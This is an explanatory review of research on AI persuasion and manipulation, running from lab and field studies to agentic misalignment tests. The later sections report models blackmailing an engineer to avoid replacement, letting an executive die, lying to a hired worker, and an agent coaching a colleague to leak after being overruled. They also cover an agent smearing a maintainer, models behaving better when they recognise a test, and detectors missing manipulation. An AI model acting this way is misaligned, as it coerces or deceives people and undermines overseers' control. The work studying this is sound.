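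In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested the mechanism more directly by removing possible causes one at a time. An AI tried to talk Americans out of a conspiracy theory they believed. The effect weakened substantially only when the researchers told the AI to persuade without facts or reasoned argument. Telling it to inform people rather than persuade them made little difference, as did roughly halving the length of its replies. If every additional claim mattered, shorter replies should have worked less well, so a few facts that answered the believers' own reasons may have been enough.

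In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven newer models on 19,145 people and found no overall benefit from telling a model to use information. The instruction made the Claude and Grok models more persuasive but OpenAI's less so. GPT-5 increased the share of people on its side by about 20 percentage points when simply told to persuade, but by only 11 when told to use information. Conversations full of sources and numbers weren't reliably more persuasive, while those that urged people to take some concrete action, such as signing a petition, were associated with larger shifts.

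The information account therefore explains a good deal, but adding facts doesn't make every model more persuasive. Chen and colleagues also found that chatbots were more persuasive than real campaign advertisements. On one immigration policy, the chatbots increased support by 20 percentage points on average, compared with about 14 for an advertisement. However, the advertisement lasted a minute at most, while the typical chat lasted seven turns.

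### Promoting conspiracy theories

If people can't easily tell true claims from false ones, a chatbot might be as good at misleading them as at informing them. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this with 3,996 Americans in four studies. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a model told to argue for or against it. In all but one study, the instructions allowed the model to invent evidence. About 91% of the theories people chose in the first three studies were false.

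In the first study, a version of GPT-4o without OpenAI's usual safeguards raised belief in a conspiracy theory by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The difference between the two effects could have been due to chance. The ordinary version did about as well in both directions. Participants rated the arguments for the conspiracy theory as stronger than those against it, and trusted AI more after hearing them.

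The truth did have one advantage that the averages alone don't show. Arguments against a theory moved 16% of people by at least 40 points, compared with 7% for arguments in favour.

The researchers then told the ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Its effect when promoting a theory fell to 4.6 points, while its effect when arguing against one stayed at 11.0. Part of the drop came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the model no longer argued for the theory as instructed. In many of these, it listed accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. When it did argue for the theory, it was still about two-thirds as persuasive as before.

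It did this partly by saying true things in a misleading way. A chatbot can mention, for example, that a government once lied about a different matter and leave the reader to draw the conclusion. Philosophers and psychologists call this paltering. Paltering fits the definition of manipulation as well as an outright lie does, but a fact-checker who checks each sentence separately will miss it. Instructing a model to be truthful therefore helps but doesn't fully prevent manipulation, and anyone who controls the model's instructions could leave that one out.

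Newer models varied widely when the researchers allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the conspiracy theories by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points. Developers can evidently build a capable model that resists this kind of misuse, though three of the four developers had not.

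Corrections worked well in the first study. After hearing the case for a theory, people learned that the AI might have misled them and talked with another AI that rebutted the first one's false claims. Their belief in the theory fell to about six points below where it had started. Correction may be harder outside an experiment, where it seldom comes within minutes and people may not know they have been misled.

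These studies included only people who rated their belief between 25 and 75, so they don't show whether a chatbot could convert a firm sceptic. They also had no control group that talked with the chatbot about something else. Costello and colleagues rely instead on earlier experiments in which conversations about unrelated topics hardly changed belief. That seems reasonable, especially since promotion and rebuttal moved people in opposite directions.

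### How often a model manipulates, and how often it works

Most of these experiments measure persuasion without separating honest argument from manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to separate the two in a study of 10,101 people, which measured how effective Gemini 3 Pro was and how prone it was to manipulate.

The researchers assigned each person to one of three groups:

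- People in the first group talked with a model that had a hidden goal and instructions to use particular manipulative techniques.
- A second group talked with a model that had the same sort of hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate. Its instructions told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation.
- The comparison group turned over information cards that favoured one side.

Each participant made a decision in one of three domains. In public policy, people gave their view of a proposal and could then sign a petition or donate part of a bonus. In finance, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and could then stake a small bonus on their choice. In health, they chose between two invented food supplements, one stronger and one with fewer side effects, and could give up part of their bonus for a trial supply. Participants believed the petitions, investments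 and supplements were real until the researchers told them otherwise at the end.

The researchers counted a belief as strengthened if it moved further in the direction it already leaned, and as flipped if it crossed the midpoint to the side the model or cards favoured. Because the cards were one-sided, the results show how much better the chatbot did than biased reading material, and its total influence may have been larger than that difference.

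The model did best in finance, where both versions changed more beliefs than the cards and got more people to stake money. In public policy, both versions also changed more beliefs and got more signatures than the cards. The model did worst in health, where the version with only a hidden goal strengthened beliefs less often than the cards did, although the version told to manipulate flipped more beliefs. Participants found the health chatbot repetitive and less knowledgeable, and its safeguards on medical topics may have held it back. The health cards, which the researchers presented as reviews from other people, were also unusually effective.

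Results also differed by country, especially between India and the other two countries, Britain and the United States. For example, Indian participants were more willing to commit money in the policy and health tasks, even though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. A developer therefore can't assume that a model tested on British voters is equally safe for Indian patients.

To measure how often the chatbot used manipulation, another AI model checked every reply for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to guilt or fear, false promises, false urgency and attempts to make people doubt their own perception. Akbulut and colleagues had validated this method only for public policy, so the rates come only from that domain. The chatbot used at least one cue in 30.3% of replies when told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when given only the hidden goal and an instruction not to deceive.

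Manipulating more often did not clearly make the chatbot more effective. In public policy, the version that manipulated more than three times as often was not significantly better at changing beliefs or behaviour. Both versions also used ordinary arguments, which may explain most of their effect. In finance and health, the version told to manipulate did better on some measures but not others.

Individual cues also had mixed results. People were less likely to move in the direction the model was pushing in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to where it disparaged other groups or made them doubt what was happening around them. These are only correlations, and the cause could run the other way. For example, a model might turn to guilt because the person is already resisting.

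A model's propensity to manipulate may not be stable across tasks. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) ranked six models by how often they manipulated in simulated tasks such as bargaining, debating and selling. The rankings in different tasks were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.055, where 1 is perfect agreement. The most manipulative model in debates was the least manipulative in sales. No humans took part, but the study suggests that a single score for how manipulative a model is would be misleading.

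### Telling people what the chatbot is for

A person who knows that a salesman works on commission can take that into account. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested whether a similar warning helps people who are talking to a chatbot. They had 1,500 British adults talk with the same persuasive AI about one of 60 policies on which earlier chatbots had been especially effective at changing minds.

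Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points in a group that saw no warning and by 13.1 points in a group that saw a prominent label stating that the content was AI-generated. It rose by only 6.3 points in a third group, which saw the label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method and the order to conceal its goal.

The plain label probably failed because at least 98% of people in every group already knew they had been talking to an AI. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers to make sure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system. This rule may help where people would otherwise be fooled, but in this experiment the label did not make the chatbot's arguments less persuasive.

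In *Just the Facts*, by contrast, warning people that the AI would try to change their minds made no detectable difference to how well it talked them out of conspiracy theories. The two results may conflict less than they seem to, because Costello and colleagues could have missed a reduction as large as the one in the British study, though probably not a much larger one. They had 132 people in the warned group and 333 in the ordinary version, and had calculated that slightly larger groups would give them an 80% chance of noticing if the effect halved.

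The warnings also differed. The British participants learned that a campaign had told the chatbot to hide its purpose, which is a good reason for suspicion, while the Americans learned only that the AI would try to change their minds. The Americans also heard arguments against theories that are often false, and a warning may weaken the effect of good evidence less than that of a partisan argument. Neither study varied these features separately, so nobody yet knows which matters.

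If disclosure works by revealing a hidden purpose, it should be most useful against a company or campaign that has to obey the law. It offers much less protection against a misaligned AI, because the developers may not know the AI's purpose. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that a disclosure depends on what the chatbot's operator reports. A misleading disclosure could reassure people who ought to be on their guard.

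### People and situations the experiments leave out

The participants were volunteers who signed up for online studies, mostly for pay. None of the researchers recruited people because they were in crisis, and no participant had been attached to the chatbot for months beforehand. The results therefore can't show how a lonely or suicidal person would respond to a companion chatbot. Akbulut and colleagues list vulnerable people, mental health, companionship and romance among the subjects that still need study.

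The conspiracy studies offer some hints about who is easier to persuade. Costello and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more, while frequent users of AI changed theirs less. A devoted user of a companion chatbot may well both trust AI and use it often, so these findings don't tell us whether such a person would be easier or harder to persuade.

The conversations were also short, usually five to 15 minutes. Repeated conversations might build on each other, or people might grow tired of them, and an eight-week field experiment provides early evidence on which happens. Payment also gives participants a reason to keep reading, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that people may not willingly sustain long political discussions with an AI outside a survey.

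Participants in the DeepMind study also could not leave the browser window to check what the model told them, which probably made the chatbot look more persuasive than it would be in ordinary life. The role-plays in which the gatekeeper may not consult anyone have a similar restriction.

The stakes were also low for participants, who changed a rating, signed a petition or gave up some pence. A misaligned AI might need an administrator to copy a secret file, and the administrator could lose their job for doing it. An AI that can shift opinions on rail fares by 13 points might persuade very few administrators or many, and we cannot learn which from experiments of this kind.

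Averages can also miss rare but severe harm. Suppose a kind of conversation would badly harm one person in 100,000. A study of 10,000 people would have about a 90% chance of including nobody who was badly harmed. If 100 million people had such conversations, about 1,000 would be badly harmed.

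## Persuasion outside the laboratory

Participants in the laboratory experiments had agreed to read what a chatbot or a human persuader wrote. In ordinary life, people can ignore a chatbot, ask it about something else or never open it. Researchers have much less evidence from outside the laboratory, but most of it suggests far smaller persuasive effects.

### Eight weeks with a covert persuader

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, describe the most direct test. They registered their plans in advance and randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups:

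- The first group used a chatbot that secretly argued against the user's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally.
- The second group used an unmodified chatbot.
- The third group used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. A standard deviation measures how widely people's views are spread. If it were 25 points on a 100-point scale, the covert chatbot would have moved people by less than one point and the open conversation by nine. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the covert shift was equivalent to 1 percentage point and the open one to 21.

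The gap could exist because the topic came up so rarely that most people heard few covert arguments, or because the arguments were weaker when they did come. The average effect is roughly the share of users who heard the arguments multiplied by the effect on each of them. The covert effect was about 9% of the open one (0.034 ÷ 0.36). If covert arguments were as strong as an open conversation, then only about 9% of users heard them. If half of users heard them, they were about 19% as strong, and if everyone did, about 9%. The yes-or-no question gives a ratio nearer 5%, and the same calculation applies.

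The average effects don't distinguish between these cases, so we need other evidence to judge which is more likely. Some of it suggests that the covert arguments were weaker. A chatbot that hides its purpose has to answer the user's question, which leaves less room for the large amount of information that gave AI its advantage over expert persuaders in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models told to argue for a side persuaded people, while ordinary informative conversations had no measurable effect. Timing also favoured the open conversation, because it came last, while the effects of covert arguments from the second week had more than a month to fade.

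Other findings suggest that secrecy should have helped. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr halved a chatbot's effect by showing people its hidden instructions. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes studies in which people discussed questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening with a language model, which the researchers told some of them was a person. Those who thought they were talking with an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw little point in trying to persuade it. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites research in which people also resisted chatbots less, because they considered them less biased and less intent on persuading.

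Rare exposure therefore seems more likely to be the main cause, since most people presumably rarely discuss any given economic policy with a chatbot. But this is a judgement about plausibility, and weaker arguments may well have contributed.

The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. That is reasonable for a chatbot that waits for users to raise the topic. A chatbot could also raise the topic itself, at the risk of annoying people or revealing that it is trying to persuade them, but the experiment didn't test that.

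### Campaign texts and influence operations

CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes how some campaigns in the 2026 US midterm elections used chatbots to start text conversations with voters. Campaigns gave the chatbots approved material and instructions on how to engage voters. The chatbots could hold thousands of conversations a day, record what people cared about and, in some cases, try to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running in heavily Republican West Virginia, used them despite being "personally pretty against AI".

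*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports figures from one campaign that used AI to text voters. Only 1.7% of the people it texted replied, and 10–20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more, much longer than a typical laboratory conversation. Out of 10,000 voters, that would be 170 who replied and 17 to 34 who stayed for at least an hour. Without the reply rate for texts from human volunteers, we can't tell whether AI did better or worse than people would have.

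A small payment doesn't seem to be enough to get most people to talk about politics with an AI. 虎嗅网's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a news feature in *Science*, describes how Yale researchers used Facebook ads to offer people a dollar for such a conversation. The ads went to 8,000 people, of whom 73 exchanged at least two rounds of messages. According to the commentary, many people do start conversations with AI themselves, and its author now routinely asks one about the news.

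Tadepalli also argues from the election results. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads, and Republicans spent about 90% of that. If the ads had worked, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

This is weak evidence, because polls can be wrong for many reasons. An AI-generated ad also can't answer a viewer's objections, so it doesn't test persuasion through conversation. The chatbots' effect would probably have been too small to see. Suppose a campaign texted 100,000 voters, 1.7% replied, and the chatbot won over one in ten of those. The campaign would gain 170 votes, or 0.17% of the people it texted. That could decide a very close race, but a four-point polling error would hide it.

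Covert influence operations seem to have struggled too. Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on operations from Russia, China and Iran that used ChatGPT. According to Tadepalli, none of the five operations in the first report scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, a six-point measure of how far an operation spreads. Scores that low mean that none gained traction with real audiences. Many used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

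However, OpenAI can report only the operations it detects, and clumsy ones are presumably easier to detect. Its first report also predates the models that beat champion debaters. In a more recent example from Tadepalli, a group called the Midas Project found hundreds of fake accounts arguing that the chip maker Nvidia should be free to sell to China. Tadepalli doubts that they changed anyone's mind. That may be right, but someone persuaded by such a post wouldn't necessarily know that a fake account had written it.

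### The Reddit experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested covert persuasion on real people without asking for their consent. They chose r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Users can award a "delta" to a reply that changes their view. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' summary of the study, cites warnings that malicious actors could use AI to manipulate public opinion.

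Between November 2024 and March 2025, their undisclosed AI accounts posted more than 1,500 comments. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) describes how this worked. For each post, the system generated 16 possible replies, had a language model compare them in a tournament, and published the winner after a random delay. In one version, models guessed the person's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts and tailored the reply to fit. Another version used a model with extra training on comments that had earned deltas. The models were instructed not to prioritise ethical considerations.

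The researchers contacted the forum's moderators on 17 March 2025, after the study had ended, and the moderators told users about it on 26 April. Users objected that nobody had asked for their consent, that the forum banned undisclosed automation, and that the accounts had profiled people and invented identities, including some that involved trauma. Reddit's chief legal officer called the researchers' actions "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Reddit banned the accounts, and the study's leader received a formal warning.

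These objections would apply even if no one had changed their mind, since manipulation causes process harm whatever its outcome. People who don't know they are in an experiment also can't withdraw from it.

Some people on the forum said the accounts had changed their minds. Publicly reported totals ranged from 6 to 12 deltas per account. If all 33 accounts in the released archive fell within that range, roughly 13–26% of their comments earned a delta. That would be a high rate, but it's hard to interpret because the forum's users had asked for counterarguments and gave up nothing by awarding a delta. Some users also questioned whether the researchers could be sure they were dealing with people rather than other bots.

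Jaidka and Ahmed studied which tactics the accounts used, not whether those tactics worked. They used a language model to label 1,532 comments and had two people check a sample of the labels in the most difficult category, appeals to cognitive biases. Both checkers agreed with about 95% of the labels they checked.

About 67% of the comments referred to other people's identities or claimed one for the writer. About 65% appealed to first-hand experience, which a language model couldn't have had. One account, for example, said it worked in tech and had met construction workers who could explain social issues better than most political analysts. About 75% cited outside sources, and 93% disagreed with or corrected the other person, often while also conceding a point. In 44%, the writer used a vivid or memorable case in place of evidence about how common something was.

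Human commenters on the forum argue differently. In earlier studies, most of their counterarguments did not appeal to authority, and those that did relied more on experience than on outside sources. The comparison is rough because the human comments came from other threads.

By inventing experiences, the covert accounts went beyond supplying facts to manipulation by deceit. The researchers had told the models to put persuasion ahead of ethics, so this isn't evidence that models would lie like this unprompted. It's also unclear whether the lies worked, because the archive doesn't record which version of the system wrote each comment, and people may have awarded deltas for the ordinary arguments around the lies.

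### Whether attention and trust are the scarce part

The Reddit accounts may have done better than the campaign texts and influence operations because people go to that forum to hear the other side. This fits Tadepalli and Simon's (2026) explanation, in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, that laboratory and field results differ because AI can easily produce good arguments but can't easily get people to listen.

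Tadepalli points out that participants in an experiment volunteer their attention and treat the AI as a trusted source by default. Their willingness to take part may also mean that they don't hold their views strongly. A door-to-door canvasser has none of these advantages. Simon calls persuasiveness the "easy" part, and says that getting someone's attention is difficult and changing a view they already hold is harder still.

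*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes getting a message to a voter from getting the voter to accept it. Simon reports its estimate that a chatbot costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaign methods. Chatbots can write arguments for almost nothing, but persuading a voter is only 25–52% cheaper because campaigns still have to pay to reach people.

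*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that the first step will remain difficult because most people will still consume little political news, even if they use AI widely. Trust may also be a problem. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) asked people in the United States and Britain to imagine that a campaigner or an AI chatbot had contacted them about a political issue. It reports that they judged outreach more harshly when it tried to persuade them and when an AI conducted it.

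Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, agrees that AI probably doesn't yet outdo professionals in the real world, but defines persuasion more broadly, to include capturing attention, building relationships and making topics appealing or unpleasant to think about. On that view, today's systems are good at one part of persuasion and unproven at the rest. This changes the forecast. If getting attention is a skill, later models might learn it, whereas a fixed shortage of attention would limit them however capable they became.

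For a misaligned AI, the shortage matters most if it has to approach strangers. It would lose nearly all of them at the first message, as the campaign did, although people who ignore a message don't report it either. An assistant that people already consult at work has their attention from the start. *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds* (Wright, 2026) describes an Anthropic study in which 86% of participants followed advice from the company's AI, Claude, but only a small fraction acknowledged that it had played a part in their decision. People who don't notice an influence are unlikely to guard against it, though following advice can be sensible, and the 86% includes anyone who would have made the same choice anyway.

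### Companion chatbots and rare cases

Companion chatbots also have their users' attention already, since users open the app themselves and some talk to it for hours a day. Many trust it with things they tell nobody else. The reason the political evidence is reassuring therefore applies much less to these users.

The eight-week experiment differs from companion use in two other ways. Its chatbot could try to persuade people only when an economic policy came up, whereas companion users usually talk about their own lives, so nearly every conversation is a chance to influence how they see their family, their prospects or themselves. The experimental chatbot also argued against what people believed, and a companion that agrees with its user meets much less resistance. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* predicts that AI will reinforce existing patterns of behaviour more than it changes them,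 which is reassuring about elections but less so about a user who already believes that nobody can help them, since AI could reinforce that belief.

Attention doesn't guarantee influence. People spend years with relatives whose politics they never adopt, and a user may enjoy spending time with a companion without taking its advice. The political field studies can't show how often companions influence people, because they didn't involve that kind of relationship.

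They also measured mostly opinions, which may be a poor guide to actions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that conversations with an AI raised the share of people who signed a petition by 19.7 percentage points. But the AI's effects on attitudes did not correlate with its effects on behaviour. A chatbot might therefore change what some people do about an issue while barely changing what they think about it, or the reverse.

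The eight-week average could also hide rare, severe effects, as laboratory averages can. Suppose one user in 1,000 moved by three standard deviations, an enormous change, and nobody else moved. The average would shift by 0.003 standard deviations, less than a tenth of the effect in the eight-week experiment and far too little for a study of that size to detect. Even a much larger study of this kind would detect only changes in political opinion, but the outcome that matters for a user in crisis is their safety.

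## Tests in which AI models pressure or recruit people to reach a goal

In almost every experiment described so far, a researcher told the model to persuade someone. A misaligned AI would have to start unprompted, to serve a goal of its own. To see whether models do this, researchers place one in an invented situation, give it a goal and an obstacle, and record what it does. The people in these situations are usually fictional too, so the tests measure how readily models try to influence people and reveal little about how well they would succeed.

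### Blackmail in a fictional company

The best-known of these tests comes from Anthropic's June 2025 study of "agentic misalignment", meaning harmful actions that an AI agent takes against its operator's wishes, for example to avoid replacement. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) describes how researchers gave Claude Opus 4, then Anthropic's flagship model, access to the internal emails of an invented company. The emails showed that the company was about to replace the model, and that the engineer behind the decision was having an affair. Claude could accept its replacement or threaten to expose the affair, and in most runs it made the threat.

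Anthropic then tested 16 models from several developers. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. The blogger Willison noted at the time, in *Agentic Misalignment*, that Anthropic knew of no such case outside a test.

Blackmail is coercion, so these results are almost no evidence of how well models persuade. The model needed a secret and an email account to make the threat, and a clumsily written threat might have worked just as well. Blackmail is still social engineering, because the model tried to reach its goal by pressuring a person.

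Anthropic conceded the main objection to the study, that it "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm". A real office assistant could have asked for a delay or written to another manager. But the models could still have chosen failure. Someone who learns on the same morning that they are losing their job and that their boss is having an affair has much the same two options, and most people wouldn't resort to blackmail. Models from rival companies behaved alike, so a quirk of one company's training is an unlikely explanation. The study shows that these models would threaten a person in some circumstances, but not how often they would do so in ordinary use, because the researchers built the scene to produce a conflict.

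The researchers also designed the test so that the model could resist replacement only by acting through a person. It could read and send email, but it couldn't stop its replacement on the computers themselves. Its choice of blackmail therefore doesn't show that it prefers manipulating people to interfering with machines. In another version, which Anthropic called "extremely contrived", the models could let a company executive die by cancelling an emergency alert, which involved no persuasion. Most of them did so when they faced both replacement and a conflict between their goal and the executive's.

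### Why later models stopped

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Teaching Claude Why* that the blackmail stemmed from a gap in Anthropic's safety training at the time. The training consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations, with hardly any examples of a model using tools such as email. In the unfamiliar setting, Claude seems to have treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way stories about AI often go. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scene had a name other than Claude. Training on invented stories about well-behaved AIs made it misbehave less, even though the stories weren't specifically about blackmail.

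If this explanation is right, the blackmail came less from a stable drive to survive than from a role the scenario prompted the model to play. The cause matters for predicting when a model will do it again, but the threat would be no less harmful to the engineer who received it.

According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has chosen blackmail in this test. But Anthropic had trained both Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenes much like the test. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training can remove the tested behaviour without fixing the underlying problem. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone, yet in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on scenes like the test.

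Their experiments suggest a better method. Examples in which the model behaved well reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%, averaged over three tests. When the examples also included the model's reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. A small set of conversations in which the model gave careful advice to a *user* facing an ethical dilemma worked as well as a set of test-like scenes 28 times larger. Because those conversations look nothing like the test, the improvement is more likely to carry over to other situations.

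A model's low rate of harmful behaviour in tests can also depend on its recognising that it is being tested. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7% when researchers suppressed its internal signs of recognising a test. That is still far below Opus 4's 96%, but it means that a model that never blackmails anyone in tests might still do so in real use.

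### A hired worker and a coached colleague

The most famous case of an AI recruiting a human dates from 2023, when the research group ARC Evals was testing OpenAI's GPT-4. The transcript in ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example* shows that the researchers made many of the decisions, though people often retell the story as one of an AI that decided to trick a stranger.

In their prompt, the researchers told GPT-4 that it couldn't solve captchas, the puzzles websites use to keep out automated programs, and that it should hire a human to open an account with a service that solves them for a fee. They gave it a login for TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, along with a false name and a debit card with $250 on it. A researcher carried out the model's browsing commands by hand. GPT-4 wrote the job description and offered $20, and a worker opened the account.

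When GPT-4 tried to log in, it encountered another captcha and proposed giving the problem to a copy of itself. The researcher replaced this idea with a reminder that the worker could solve captchas, and GPT-4 went back to ask for help. The worker jokingly asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 reasoned that it should not reveal that it was, and claimed to have a vision impairment. No one had suggested that lie, although GPT-4 may have inferred from the false name that it should pass as human. By the time GPT-4 submitted the worker's solution, the captcha had expired, and the researcher ended the test.

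The researchers chose to involve a person, both at the start and when the model got stuck, and GPT-4 produced the lie. The worker was also being paid to help.

In one simulation by Lynch and colleagues, the model came up with the recruiting itself. Claude Opus 4.5 played Atlas, an assistant to a safety team in a fictional version of Anthropic. Another AI played the human colleagues, with instructions never to hint at taking anything outside the company. Atlas found that older test results contradicted a safety claim the company was about to publish. It raised the problem with the colleague responsible, then the team lead, then the company's leadership. The leadership replied that they had seen the files and were confident in the result, and Atlas accepted this.

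After the product launched, the colleague responsible suddenly resigned and the older results disappeared from the shared drive. Atlas tried to email outside auditors, but the system blocked the message. Atlas could also read a channel shared with other companies but couldn't post in it. It then turned to Jenny, a junior researcher who shared its concern. Atlas gave her evidence she wouldn't have found alone and listed the ways a human could pass it on. It also told her when outside researchers began asking related questions. It then helped her word a post that looked like a routine question about methods, and she published it.

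It is hard to say whether Atlas manipulated Jenny. Its statements to her were true within the story, and it warned her that she might lose her job. She approached it several times herself and asked for help in making the post look innocent. But Atlas kept giving her reasons to act while saying that it wasn't asking her to. Someone checking its messages for lies or threats would have found little to object to. Because each step looked reasonable on its own, Lynch and colleagues had no reliable automatic way to count this pattern.

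The researchers could count how often a model itself sent confidential information outside the company. None of the 13 models they compared did so in more than three of 20 runs, and six never did. Even these figures don't estimate how often this happens in real workplaces, because the researchers were looking for failures and adjusted their scenes until they found some. Jenny was also played by an AI, and a real employee with a job to lose might have ended the chat.

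### An agent that attacked a stranger's reputation

In February 2026, an AI agent calling itself MJ Rathbun targeted a real person. It had submitted code to matplotlib, a popular free library for drawing charts, and one of the maintainers who decide what goes into the library rejected it. The agent then researched the maintainer and published a personal attack of about 1,100 words. The maintainer, who describes the incident in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, believes the agent was trying to shame them into accepting the code. The agent later posted an apology.

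The person who ran the agent came forward anonymously and denied having ordered the attack or read it beforehand. The operator said they gave the agent very little supervision, typically in replies such as "you respond, dont ask me". A file describing the agent's personality included the phrase "scientific programming God" and an instruction not to back down when it was right. The file had no instruction to attack anyone, and it included a rule against being unpleasant to people.

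Nobody can verify this account. The maintainer estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human wrote it while posing as an AI. The agent worked almost continuously for 59 hours and produced long articles faster than a person could have researched them, which supports the first explanation. But the operator had reason to play down their own part, and could have invented the personality file.

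If the agent did act alone, this is a real example of an AI pressuring the person whose decision stood in its way, as the blackmail test simulated. The UK AI Security Institute's agent, which tried to deceive a real person in July 2026, is another. In both cases someone else set the overall task, and the agent chose an objectionable way to pursue it.

### Persuasion nobody asked for

A model may also try to influence people unprompted by arguing for a view in an ordinary conversation. In *Emergent Persuasion*, Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025) tested what would make a model do this. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that anyone can download, and 600 claims ranging from harmless opinions to plainly harmful advice. They removed all instructions to persuade, had a simulated user begin each conversation by doubting a claim, and counted how often the model's first reply argued for it.

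The researchers first tried steering, which means adjusting a model's internal activity while it runs so that it shows more of some trait. Steering the model towards being evil, sycophantic or prone to making things up did not reliably make it argue more, and neither did steering it with a signal extracted from examples of persuasion. This counts against the idea that any shift towards a bad character also makes a model try to persuade people.

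Fine-tuning, or further training on chosen examples, had a much greater effect. The researchers trained one version on examples of an "evil" character and the other on ordinary arguments about harmless topics, after removing all the deceptive ones.

| Type of claim | Original model | After training on honest, harmless arguments | After training on an "evil" character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories | 23% | 59% | 70% |
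| Weakening human control of AI | 25% | 33% | 59% |
| Plainly harmful acts | 0% | 4% | 82% |

The middle column is more worrying for ordinary developers, because few of them would train an evil character on purpose. A company might well train a chatbot on good sales arguments and find that it had also become more likely to argue for conspiracy theories. The increase was small, though, when it came to arguing for plainly harmful acts.

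The study used one small model and one set of persuasive examples, and another AI judged what counted as an attempt. It found a habit of arguing, but no evidence that the model was spreading these beliefs for some further purpose. Giving a model a goal can also lead to some manipulation, as it did in the DeepMind experiments even when the model was instructed not to deceive people.

In *Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions*, Pi, Becker and Bettison (2025) instructed AI assistants to steer simulated users towards worse choices in eight situations. In one, the user was wondering whether to report wrongdoing at work. The assistant praised the honesty of the user's father, described how reporting might ruin the user's career, and then offered an alternative that sounded safer and would let the user keep feeding their dog.

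Assistants that planned ahead and had an extra exchange with the simulated user achieved their goal in 36% of cases, compared with 15% without the extra exchange. Users often refused when an assistant openly opposed their aim, so the assistants that planned ahead tended to agree first and raise doubts later. An automatic detector almost never flagged an assistant wrongly, but it missed 73% of the manipulative ones. When it scored each conversation from 0 to 10 instead of answering yes or no, it missed 20%. Real users might be harder or easier to sway.

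### People who campaign for a chatbot

People may also act on a chatbot's behalf even if the model didn't plan it. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users had grown attached to GPT-4o, and their protests led the company to restore it for paying subscribers within days. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026, despite further protests.

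GPT-4o didn't have to organise the campaign to keep it available. Its training had rewarded answers that people liked, and people tend to defend what they like. An AI that aimed to avoid replacement would benefit from a similar campaign, so developers could face this pressure whether or not a model had sought it. The campaign kept GPT-4o available for about six more months. The models in the blackmail tests could not have gained a real extension, because the scenarios were fictional.

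*The Rise of Parasitic AI*, an essay Adele Lopez posted on the forum LessWrong in September 2025, draws on public posts by people whose chatbots, often GPT-4o, had taken on a mystical persona that claimed to be conscious. Some users built websites for the persona or campaigned for AI rights. Others shared texts meant to bring out a similar persona in other people's chatbots. Lopez calls these personas parasitic because they appear to spread at the user's expense.

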